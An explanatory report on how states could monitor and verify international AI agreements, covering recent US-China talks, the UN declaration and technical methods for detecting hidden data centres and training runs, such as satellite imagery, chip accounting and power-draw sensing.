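# Monitoring and enforcing international AI agreements: states, firms and whistleblowers

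## What AI commitments exist between states, and what does checking them involve?

International AI agreements are promises that governments make to each other, or that companies make to governments, about how they will build, use and sell artificial intelligence. Most date from the past four years, when many officials came to believe that AI could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and might one day escape its makers' control. As in arms control, a government that restrains itself while a rival does not may end up weaker and no safer. States may therefore refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on one another, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues.

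Developers train a large AI model by running a vast amount of arithmetic over text, images and other data until the model performs well. Training uses thousands of specialised chips at once, housed in warehouse-sized data centres, and developers need more of the same chips to run the model for its users. People in the field call this computing power *compute* and measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

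### Limits on compute, safety commitments and export commitments

A limit on compute would cap the size of a training run or the number of chips that a country or company may operate. No binding treaty sets such a limit, but there are proposals for one and research on how states might check compliance.

Safety commitments are promises about conduct, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious accidents. Most are voluntary. Governments and companies have signed a fair number, including the statements of the AI summits in Seoul and Paris and the White House Accord of September 2026, and none of these is legally binding.

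Export commitments concern who may buy AI chips, and the most important ones are American. US law forbids anyone to send the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the rules, which still apply after a chip leaves the US. A dealer in Malaysia who resells a controlled chip to a Chinese firm breaks American law, even if he has never been to the US. But BIS officers can't search a Malaysian warehouse on their own authority, so in practice enforcement abroad depends on whether other governments will let officials in, share customs records or bring charges themselves.

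Export control is not a treaty, since China never agreed to go without the chips and the US government changes the limits when it likes. Nvidia's H200 is currently the most advanced chip that Chinese firms can buy under licence, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that an interim rule of November 2026 also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Export control still has by far the fullest record of enforcement in this field, including actual smuggling cases and penalties, so it supplies most of the evidence about what checking can achieve.

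The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Both routes run largely through third countries.

### Where things stand in December 2026

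American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, at Woodside in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the American delegation wanted to talk about runaway AI at a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese side dismissed this as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The two governments did agree that November, in Peru, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments.

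In September 2026 the United States and China held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

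The United States and China agreed to exchange views and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but neither undertook to limit anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements so far leave open who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident and what should follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for its report *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. His example of a likely trigger was an autonomous AI program breaking into websites in the other country. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but there seems to be no public report that it took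 place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "no major military operation", which are very different promises. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It's hard to see how either side could show that the other had broken it.

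A wider group of countries issued a declaration in New York on 21 September, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, which did not itself adopt it. Counts of the signatories differ. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* lists twenty countries plus the European Union, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) gives 21, and enikos.gr's *AI* gives 22. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not join.

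Under the declaration, as quoted by enikos.gr, states would *consider* creating an international institution for AI. According to Mesazhi, it would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems pass certain thresholds of capability. Some coverage made this sound like a demand for a global regulator. Fakty's *Контроль над ШІ* (2026), for instance, says UN members "must" create an institution that sets norms and carries out checks. The signatories also want mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious safety incidents, but no slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who organised the declaration with Norway's prime minister, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He left open whether it should sit within the UN, so that nobody would reject it on that ground alone.

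That caution was presumably meant for Trump, who told the Assembly a day later that the US would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's absence is harder to explain. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), so it is unlikely to have stayed out because of the venue. Three founders of OpenAI had already proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA in 2023, and the UN Secretary-General backed the idea. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that within a year many analysts had given up on a single institution and expected a patchwork instead.

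There is one binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union) opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. Parties commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no limit on compute, excludes national defence and lets parties exempt national security. To check compliance, each party reports to a conference of the parties and sets up a domestic oversight body, but there are no outside inspections of data centres.

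### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose two states agree that nobody on their territory will train a model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). *Monitoring* is gathering information about what each state is doing, from sources such as photographs of building sites, electricity records and computer logs. *Verification* is judging from that information whether the state is keeping to the limit. *Enforcement* is whatever consequences follow if it isn't. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) uses "verification" for the whole process by which states assess each other's compliance, but it helps to separate gathering from judging because two governments can disagree about what the same photograph proves.

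Harack and colleagues also distinguish checks a state can do alone from checks that need the other side's help. Arms-control negotiators call the first kind *national technical means*, which include satellites and intercepted communications. A state can use these to see broadly what a rival is doing, such as how many power lines and data centres it is building, but not to determine reliably which computations run inside the data centres. For that, the rival has to help prove its own compliance, for example by letting in inspectors or accepting monitoring devices.

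### Why checkers look at chips

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and hide them on a small drive. Compute depends on chips, which are much easier to control because they are physical objects, as Harack and colleagues observe. Nvidia designs most advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, so a record of sales could in principle account for a large share of the world's supply. China is building its own chip industry, which would weaken this advantage if it succeeds, though Bessent thinks it is many years behind.

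Large training runs also use enough chips and electricity to be conspicuous. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If each chip achieves 40% of that in practice, 30,000 of them can perform roughly 10^24 operations a day and reach the limit of 10^26 in a little over three months. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they need up to 21 megawatts, not counting cooling. Baker and colleagues study only activity on this scale, with thousands of chips running for several months, and would leave smaller users alone.

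Inspecting chips can't show what a model is for or whether it is safe. The same hardware doing the same kind of arithmetic can train a model that predicts the weather or one that finds holes in a hospital's computer systems. A FLOP count is also a crude guide to danger. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a limit that restrains developers today may allow a far more powerful model in two years. Baker and colleagues concede that a checker may establish beyond doubt that a model stayed under a numerical limit, but someone still has to show that the limit is related to the risk. Chip inventories also can't be used to check the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, because they don't record whether an officer approved a strike.

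Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying rules about AI in weapons as very limited now and still limited after the same five years.

### Declared and undeclared activity

A checker can test a party's description of its *declared* activity, meaning the activity it has reported. *Undeclared* activity has not been reported, so the checker has to find it first.

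Suppose one of the two states in the example declares a data centre with 30,000 H100s and reports a training run there of 9 × 10^25 FLOP between January and March, just under the limit. Inspectors can compare the report with the electricity records, or rerun a sample of the training to see whether they get the same result. If everything fits, the declaration is probably true. But if the state has another 30,000 chips in a disused factory, checks at the first site won't reveal them. Undeclared training could also take place at the declared site, if the operators paused the declared run for two weeks and trained something else on the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of accounting for all the computing time at known data centres from that of making sure nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

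### Missed violations and false alarms

Those checking compliance can miss a violation or report one that never happened. Both errors occurred in Iraq. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and found no violations. Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium elsewhere, which the inspectors learned only after the 1991 war. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded, claiming that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but later searches found no stockpiles.

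Making a test more sensitive usually reduces missed violations but increases false alarms, which can easily outnumber real ones when violations are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 data centres are in breach, and a test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would catch nine violators but also flag about 50 innocent sites, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly be accusing states that had complied, but waiting for certainty would give violators months to finish a training run.

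The usual remedy is to look more closely at whatever the test has flagged, and this step depends most on the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of guilt, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. With AI, refusal is weaker evidence of guilt, because the data centre may also hold military work or a company's most valuable secrets. A state with nothing illegal to hide may therefore still have good reason to keep a rival's inspectors out.

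## Can a hidden data centre or training run be detected from outside?

A government that can't send inspectors into a rival's data centres can still monitor them from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the first lists of ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs, intended as a starting point. Five of its ten methods need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing (mostly satellite images), energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The other five require access to sites or specially designed chips. Later surveys add cyber and signals intelligence.

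Most of these methods work well on large data centres and training runs but badly on small ones, so it helps to know how large an operation a violator would need.

### The size of a forbidden run

A state that wanted to reach the limit of 10^26 FLOP within 90 days would need roughly 32,000 H100 chips. This assumes, as before, that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, a figure that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also uses as an example. At that speed, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days.

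The chip's own 700 watts exclude the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment in each server, and the cooling for all of it. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a round 1 kilowatt. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which allows for cooling, the whole run draws 45 MW, compared with 32 to 39 MW at the lower figures. The 40% figure matters about as much. The run needs 43,000 chips at 30% and 26,000 at 50%.

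A patient violator needs far less. Spread over a year, the same run takes about 8,000 chips and 11 MW.

Newer chips also need less power for the same amount of computing. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each of which does the work of roughly two and a half H100s. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has the computing power of 1,019,000 H100s and uses 824 MW before cooling. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% across the large AI data centres that Epoch covers, which would bring Abilene's total to about 1.05 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that Google's Nebraska site will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028, or less than 0.6 kilowatts each with the same overhead.

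| Hardware | Run of 90 days | Run of one year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 8,000 chips, 11 MW |
| Blackwell, as at Abilene | 13,000 chips, 34 MW | 3,200 chips, 8 MW |
| Google's projected mix at Omaha in 2028 | 18 MW | 4.5 MW |

These are ordinary sizes for a data centre. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 MW, and said this was probably an undercount. Epoch AI's list of 96 AI sites runs from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, so a 45 MW facility would be among the smallest on it.

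### Satellite and thermal images

Satellite images show the size of a building and the equipment around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what analysts look for: large halls with flat, pale roofs, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers or chillers with visible fans. A hall on its own looks much like a warehouse, and it probably is one if it has only lorries and loading bays along its edges.

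Cooling equipment is the best clue to a data centre's power, because nearly all the electricity that enters leaves as heat. Epoch's researchers count the fans and measure their diameter, but they told TechSpot that the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, when the expected capacity was 300 MW. A site estimated at 45 MW might therefore have as little as 25 MW or as much as 90 MW. Such estimates can identify a site worth investigating, but they are too imprecise to show whether it exceeded a limit by 20%.

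Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest facility satellites can reliably detect is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. At that size, the chips fit into roughly 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or chiller plants, which are rare on buildings so small. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container cooled by a few outdoor air-conditioning units.

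The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one piece of open research, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. They add that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar judgement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from a research institute that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. They rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100s, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100.

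The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious. In a report that concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, it considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. They are much better for watching a known site grow. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. At Colossus, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15. Both checks worked, but the observers knew where to look and could compare the pictures with a public statement or permit, neither of which would exist for a secret site.

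Thermal images record heat, so they can show whether a facility is running as well as whether it exists. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is hard to mask. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an experiment in which analysts used thermal satellite images to conclude that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably operating again. Those analysts already knew that the building was a reactor. An unknown building with a warm roof could be a factory or house a bank's servers, and the roof's temperature won't show whether the building contains AI chips.

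### Electricity data

A data centre draws a large and almost constant load, whereas most commercial buildings use much less after hours. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously have the same pattern. The US government's energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants draw loads comparable to those of the largest data centres, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre.

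A monitor doesn't need electricity records to find the largest sites, because their transmission lines show up in satellite images. Detailed records matter for smaller sites, but they belong to utilities, which may well answer to the government under suspicion. It is therefore a stretch to say that this method needs no consent, although Wasil and colleagues allow for obtaining the data by espionage. Even with full records, a 100-kilowatt load would be lost among millions of mid-sized commercial customers, and the records may not include power that a site generates for itself.

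Electricity use can also give a rough estimate of how much computing took place. Wasil and colleagues compare this to how economists used China's energy consumption to question its reported growth. But the estimate depends heavily on the hardware. A steady 45 MW for 90 days yields 10^26 FLOP on H100s and about 2.5 × 10^26 on the mix of chips that Google may have at Omaha in 2028. A checker who doesn't know which chips are inside can't tell whether the operator has exceeded the limit.

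### Customs and financial records

Customs records show what crosses a border, in what quantity and to whom. A country that imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres could hold may have a hidden one. Financial intelligence tracks payments, usually through banks that must report suspicious ones. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's report in the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million.

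A forbidden run would involve larger sums. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips would cost about $1 billion for the 90-day run and about $250 million for the year-long run. A trading company with no history in computing would struggle to explain such a purchase, but a cloud company would not, since Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Google's Omaha site alone at $9 billion.

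Import and bank records can help reveal a data centre whatever the size of its building, though a buyer can split one large order into many small ones. A more serious weakness is that a state can make its own chips and pay for them from its own budget, leaving no import entry or foreign bank transfer. I expect these records to catch companies and smugglers much more often than government programmes.

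### Cyber and signals intelligence

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications or break into computer networks. This is the only method on the list that could, with luck, reveal both where a data centre is and what it is computing. There is also no obvious minimum size of facility it can detect, because a careless message can reveal as much about a small facility as about a large one.

Nobody knows how often outside detection would work. Koopmanschap and Barten decline to estimate the smallest cluster it could find, because good concealment can suppress the signals it relies on. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence, including human sources, as one of six possible layers of verification, but treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They also warn that intelligence work is adversarial and that third parties can't easily check its results. For example, an intercepted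 order to "keep the new cluster off the register" might refer to a treaty violation or to a lawful military system that its owners want to keep secret. The agency that intercepted the order may be unwilling to show the full message to anyone who could help determine which.

### Counting chips

Instead of searching for buildings, a checker can try subtracting the number of AI chips whose whereabouts are known from the total ever made. The remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding. The method is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC has a near-monopoly on manufacturing the chips, and only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

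Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to estimate how many chips a hidden cluster could contain. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these 3.4 million, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

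A million H100s could complete the 10^26 run in three days, so this ceiling is far too high to rule out a violation. The forbidden run needs only 32,000 chips, or 0.16% of the 20.2 million total. If the production estimate is 1% too low, about 200,000 chips go uncounted, enough for six such runs at once. Smuggling adds more uncertainty than that. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. The gap between those two figures is nearly thirty times the number of chips the run requires.

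It is also much easier to trace a chip to its owner than to a building. When Koopmanschap and Barten made their calculation, Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips. (TechSpot reported that 15% were hidden, apparently a misreading.) The five sites with the most computing power on Epoch's current list together hold the equivalent of 4.4 million H100s, so its coverage has probably grown since. But a chip that belongs to a well-known company can still be in an undeclared building, particularly if the company's own government wants it there.

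This accounting also depends on who will share their records. The US government can ask Nvidia for sales records and press Taiwan and South Korea for the rest. China would need the same records to check on the United States, but American companies have little reason to hand them over without an agreement. For chips made in China, the positions are reversed.

Chip accounting looks much better for future production. If checkers follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the hidden stock can't grow, and they only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for the most advanced chips infeasible for now, because such plants are too large and complex. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for data centres. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful even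 for finding clusters as small as sixteen H100s. That seems optimistic for chips that dealers have already sold, given the size of the errors.

### Can a large project stay hidden?

The very largest AI projects are too big to hide, but smaller ones that still matter may not be. Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has over 1,000 MW of computing equipment, and no government could keep a site that size off satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal. But they conclude that nobody could rule out a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if its owner was trying to hide it. The 90-day run falls inside that range and the year-long run falls below it.

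The owner may not need to hide the building. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that non-AI work used more than 80% of data centres' electricity in 2024. A 45 MW AI facility could therefore pass as a commercial or government data centre, and an outsider would have equal reason to suspect hundreds of similar sites.

A violator could also split a training run across several sites. Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly, but by 2024 Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres connected by its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with twenty sites of 5,000, and argue that it would readily accept a 30% rise in cost. On that assumption, the 90-day run would need about 42,000 chips at eight or nine sites of 7 MW each, all too small for satellites to detect reliably.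 Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that dispersal causes even smaller losses, and conclude that rules would have to cover small data centres too.

This argument leaves out that every extra site is another chance to be caught. If a checker has an independent 20% chance of finding each of nine sites, the chance of finding at least one is 87%. At 5% each, it is 37%. But finding a single 7 MW site would prove only that somebody had failed to declare some chips, not that a training run of 10^26 FLOP had taken place.

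Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will cover one another's gaps. This works to some extent, since customs records may reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above. But a smaller project is harder to detect by several methods at once, because it needs less cooling, less electricity and smaller purchases.

More efficient algorithms may be the hardest problem in the long run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 H100s today would take about 3,600 in two years, drawing 5 MW. States could leave the limit at 10^26 FLOP, where violations are easier to spot, but it would become irrelevant as algorithms improved. Or they could lower the limit and try to find much smaller facilities. The draft treaty by Scher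 and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which about 320 H100s could reach in 90 days on less than half a megawatt. Satellite images and electricity data would be nearly useless for detecting a violation of that size.

A state that already has large declared data centres may not need a hidden one to carry out a secret training run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. It could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days without any change to its buildings, power lines or number of chips.

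## What could inspectors and monitoring devices establish at a known data centre?

A checker needs people or instruments inside Colossus 2 to notice it switching from answering users' questions to a forbidden training run, and the host government has to let them in. Inspectors could start work as soon as the government agreed. Most of the instruments exist only as designs, though researchers tested early versions of some on real chips in 2026.

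### Counting chips, seals and cameras

Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme that needs no new technology. A state declares its data centres and the number of AI chips in each. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Seals that break visibly when someone opens a cabinet can protect individual racks. The IAEA uses cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and Baker and colleagues suggest copying its practice of checking a building against its plans during construction, so that the owner can't add a hidden room.

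A chip count limits how much computation a site could have done in a given time. A data centre with 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors who trust the count can mostly ignore what the chips are computing, unless the site is working with others. At Colossus 2, the same run takes under three days, so the count alone can't rule it out.

Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding this problem by restricting the cables. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model sends to its users, but not the far larger volume of data chips exchange during training. A single group of 128 H100s would take about 62 years to reach the limit. Inspectors would need physical access but would not see any code,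 and existing equipment would need only small changes. However, the scheme suits only sites that have given up large-scale training, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken it.

Inspectors can visit declared sites routinely or make a *challenge inspection*, at short notice, of a site where they suspect a violation. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* At that rate, little more than two per facility, a data centre could easily complete a three-day training run between inspections. They also describe the much more intensive monitoring under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years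 and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked because missiles had to leave through the gate, but inspectors at a data centre's gate would miss a trained model sent out over a network cable.

A challenge inspection also tends to come too late. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards, but a training run produces a file that the owner can copy elsewhere and then delete from the site. Inspectors who reached Colossus 2 a week after a tip-off would probably find its 1.1 million chips being used legally, so they need records made during the suspected training run.

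Baker and colleagues propose three technical ways of making such records: features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure them from outside. (Their other three layers of verification rely on people, such as whistleblowers.)

### Security features inside the chip

Many chips already have *secure boot*, which stops them from starting unless an authorised party has approved their system software. If that party is the checker, the software can keep a record that the operator can't alter. Baker and colleagues outline the procedure:

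1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or *inference* (running a finished model), and where in memory the model and data will be.
2. The system software tests this declaration against the code and the data passing through the chip, or logs enough for someone to test it later.
3. The chip signs a certificate with a secret key, confirming which code and data produced which result.
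4. The chip also keeps a count of its certificates in secure storage, so the operator can't quietly delete one.

The checker then compares the certificates with what the operator has reported. Another feature, *Confidential Computing*, can keep the model, the data and the code secret. Both parties supply encrypted data to a program they have examined beforehand, and the chip releases only the result, which may be just "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

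Monitoring built into a chip gives the most direct view of what the chip is computing, but the party being checked owns the chip and may have designed it too. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. A government intent on cheating would have far greater resources than a student. Inspectors could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare them with the published design. However, hardware flaws generally can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

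The second step is also unsolved, because the operator can disguise a model in memory as something else. Developers have published a limited version of the certificates, but it is far from a complete record that would withstand a hostile state.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies some of the data that chips send one another, including the small programs, called *kernels*, that tell each chip what to do. The checker re-runs a sample of these kernels to confirm that they do what the operator claims, and then tests whether the traffic as a whole fits the declared job.

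To protect the operator's secrets, this analysis would take place in a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre that both sides guard. The checker supplies and secures the computers so that the operator can't rig the result. The operator watches the people and cables leaving the room so that only an agreed amount of information gets out.

Taps can go on existing equipment, but they would have to record random samples because of the volume of data. A connection between servers may carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Connections between individual chips carry about ten times as much and often use proprietary technology, which manufacturers would have to redesign. The operator must also leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. Baker and colleagues say that even with perfect recordings, nobody yet knows how to prove that a cluster ran only the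 declared job.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid much of this by tapping only the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Passive splitters copy the signal from each optical fibre, and a device computes a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later pick any stretch of traffic and demand the original data, which goes to a facility that tests it for compliance without revealing it. If the data supplied doesn't match the hash, the operator has changed it.

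A cheat could still hide messages in the exact timing of the data or in each packet's headers, so the design includes a gateway that removes these signals. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The aim is to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through the cables. The run could still happen, and somebody could carry the model out on a drive, so the site would also need guards and cameras.

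### Accounting for time and energy

External sensors avoid relying on the suspect's chips. Baker and colleagues would use them for *compute accounting*, which means adding up everything the chips could have done and subtracting what the operator has declared. In its simplest form the checker measures how many hours the chips were active and calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

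chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice. The data centre in the earlier example has 30,000 H100s and a declared run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. Its chips were active for 64.8 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the declared run accounts for 62.5 million of them, which leaves very little for anything else.

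But if the operator has secretly reached 50%, the declared run took only 50 million chip-hours. The remaining 14.8 million are enough for another 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, over a quarter of the limit. The checker could assume 50% to be safe, but then an honest operator who achieves 40% would have nearly a quarter of its chip-hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators become more efficient, but it would be strange for the United States and China to do this for each other.

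Measuring energy instead of time turns out to be a weak check by itself. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a perfect electricity meter would fail to rule out. The energy cost of an operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the savings on something else. Leaving out uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the limit is:

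hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

Suppose the declared work could plausibly use between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy per operation, and each hidden operation uses 0.5. For every 100 declared operations, a cheat could save up to 30 units, enough to run up to 60 hidden operations. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's remaining time.

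Using measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older chip, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that an operator could hide at most 1.16 times the computation the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. This upper bound may combine savings that no real operator could achieve together, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the same amount.

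When every restriction in the paper was applied, including letting the checker re-run the declared work under observed conditions, the bound fell to 0.059, or 5.9%. If that held for the 30,000 H100s, it would leave room for about 1.4 × 10^25 hidden FLOP in 90 days, a seventh of the limit. That is tolerable at an ordinary data centre, but the very largest would need a tighter bound, because 5.9% at Colossus 2 would be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five forbidden runs.

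### Recognising training by its power use

Sensors may do better at identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, a chip repeatedly processes a batch of data and then adjusts the model, and the adjustment shows up in its electricity use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and everything else with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

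They then tried to fool the detector. The most successful disguise trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed this with large amounts of inference. A detector prepared for other disguises caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power at each adjustment raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a violator would need more chips or time.

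A detector of this sort may fail against a disguise its makers did not anticipate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore tested the reverse approach on an H200. He recorded the chip's supply current while it was idle and while it ran inference, and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

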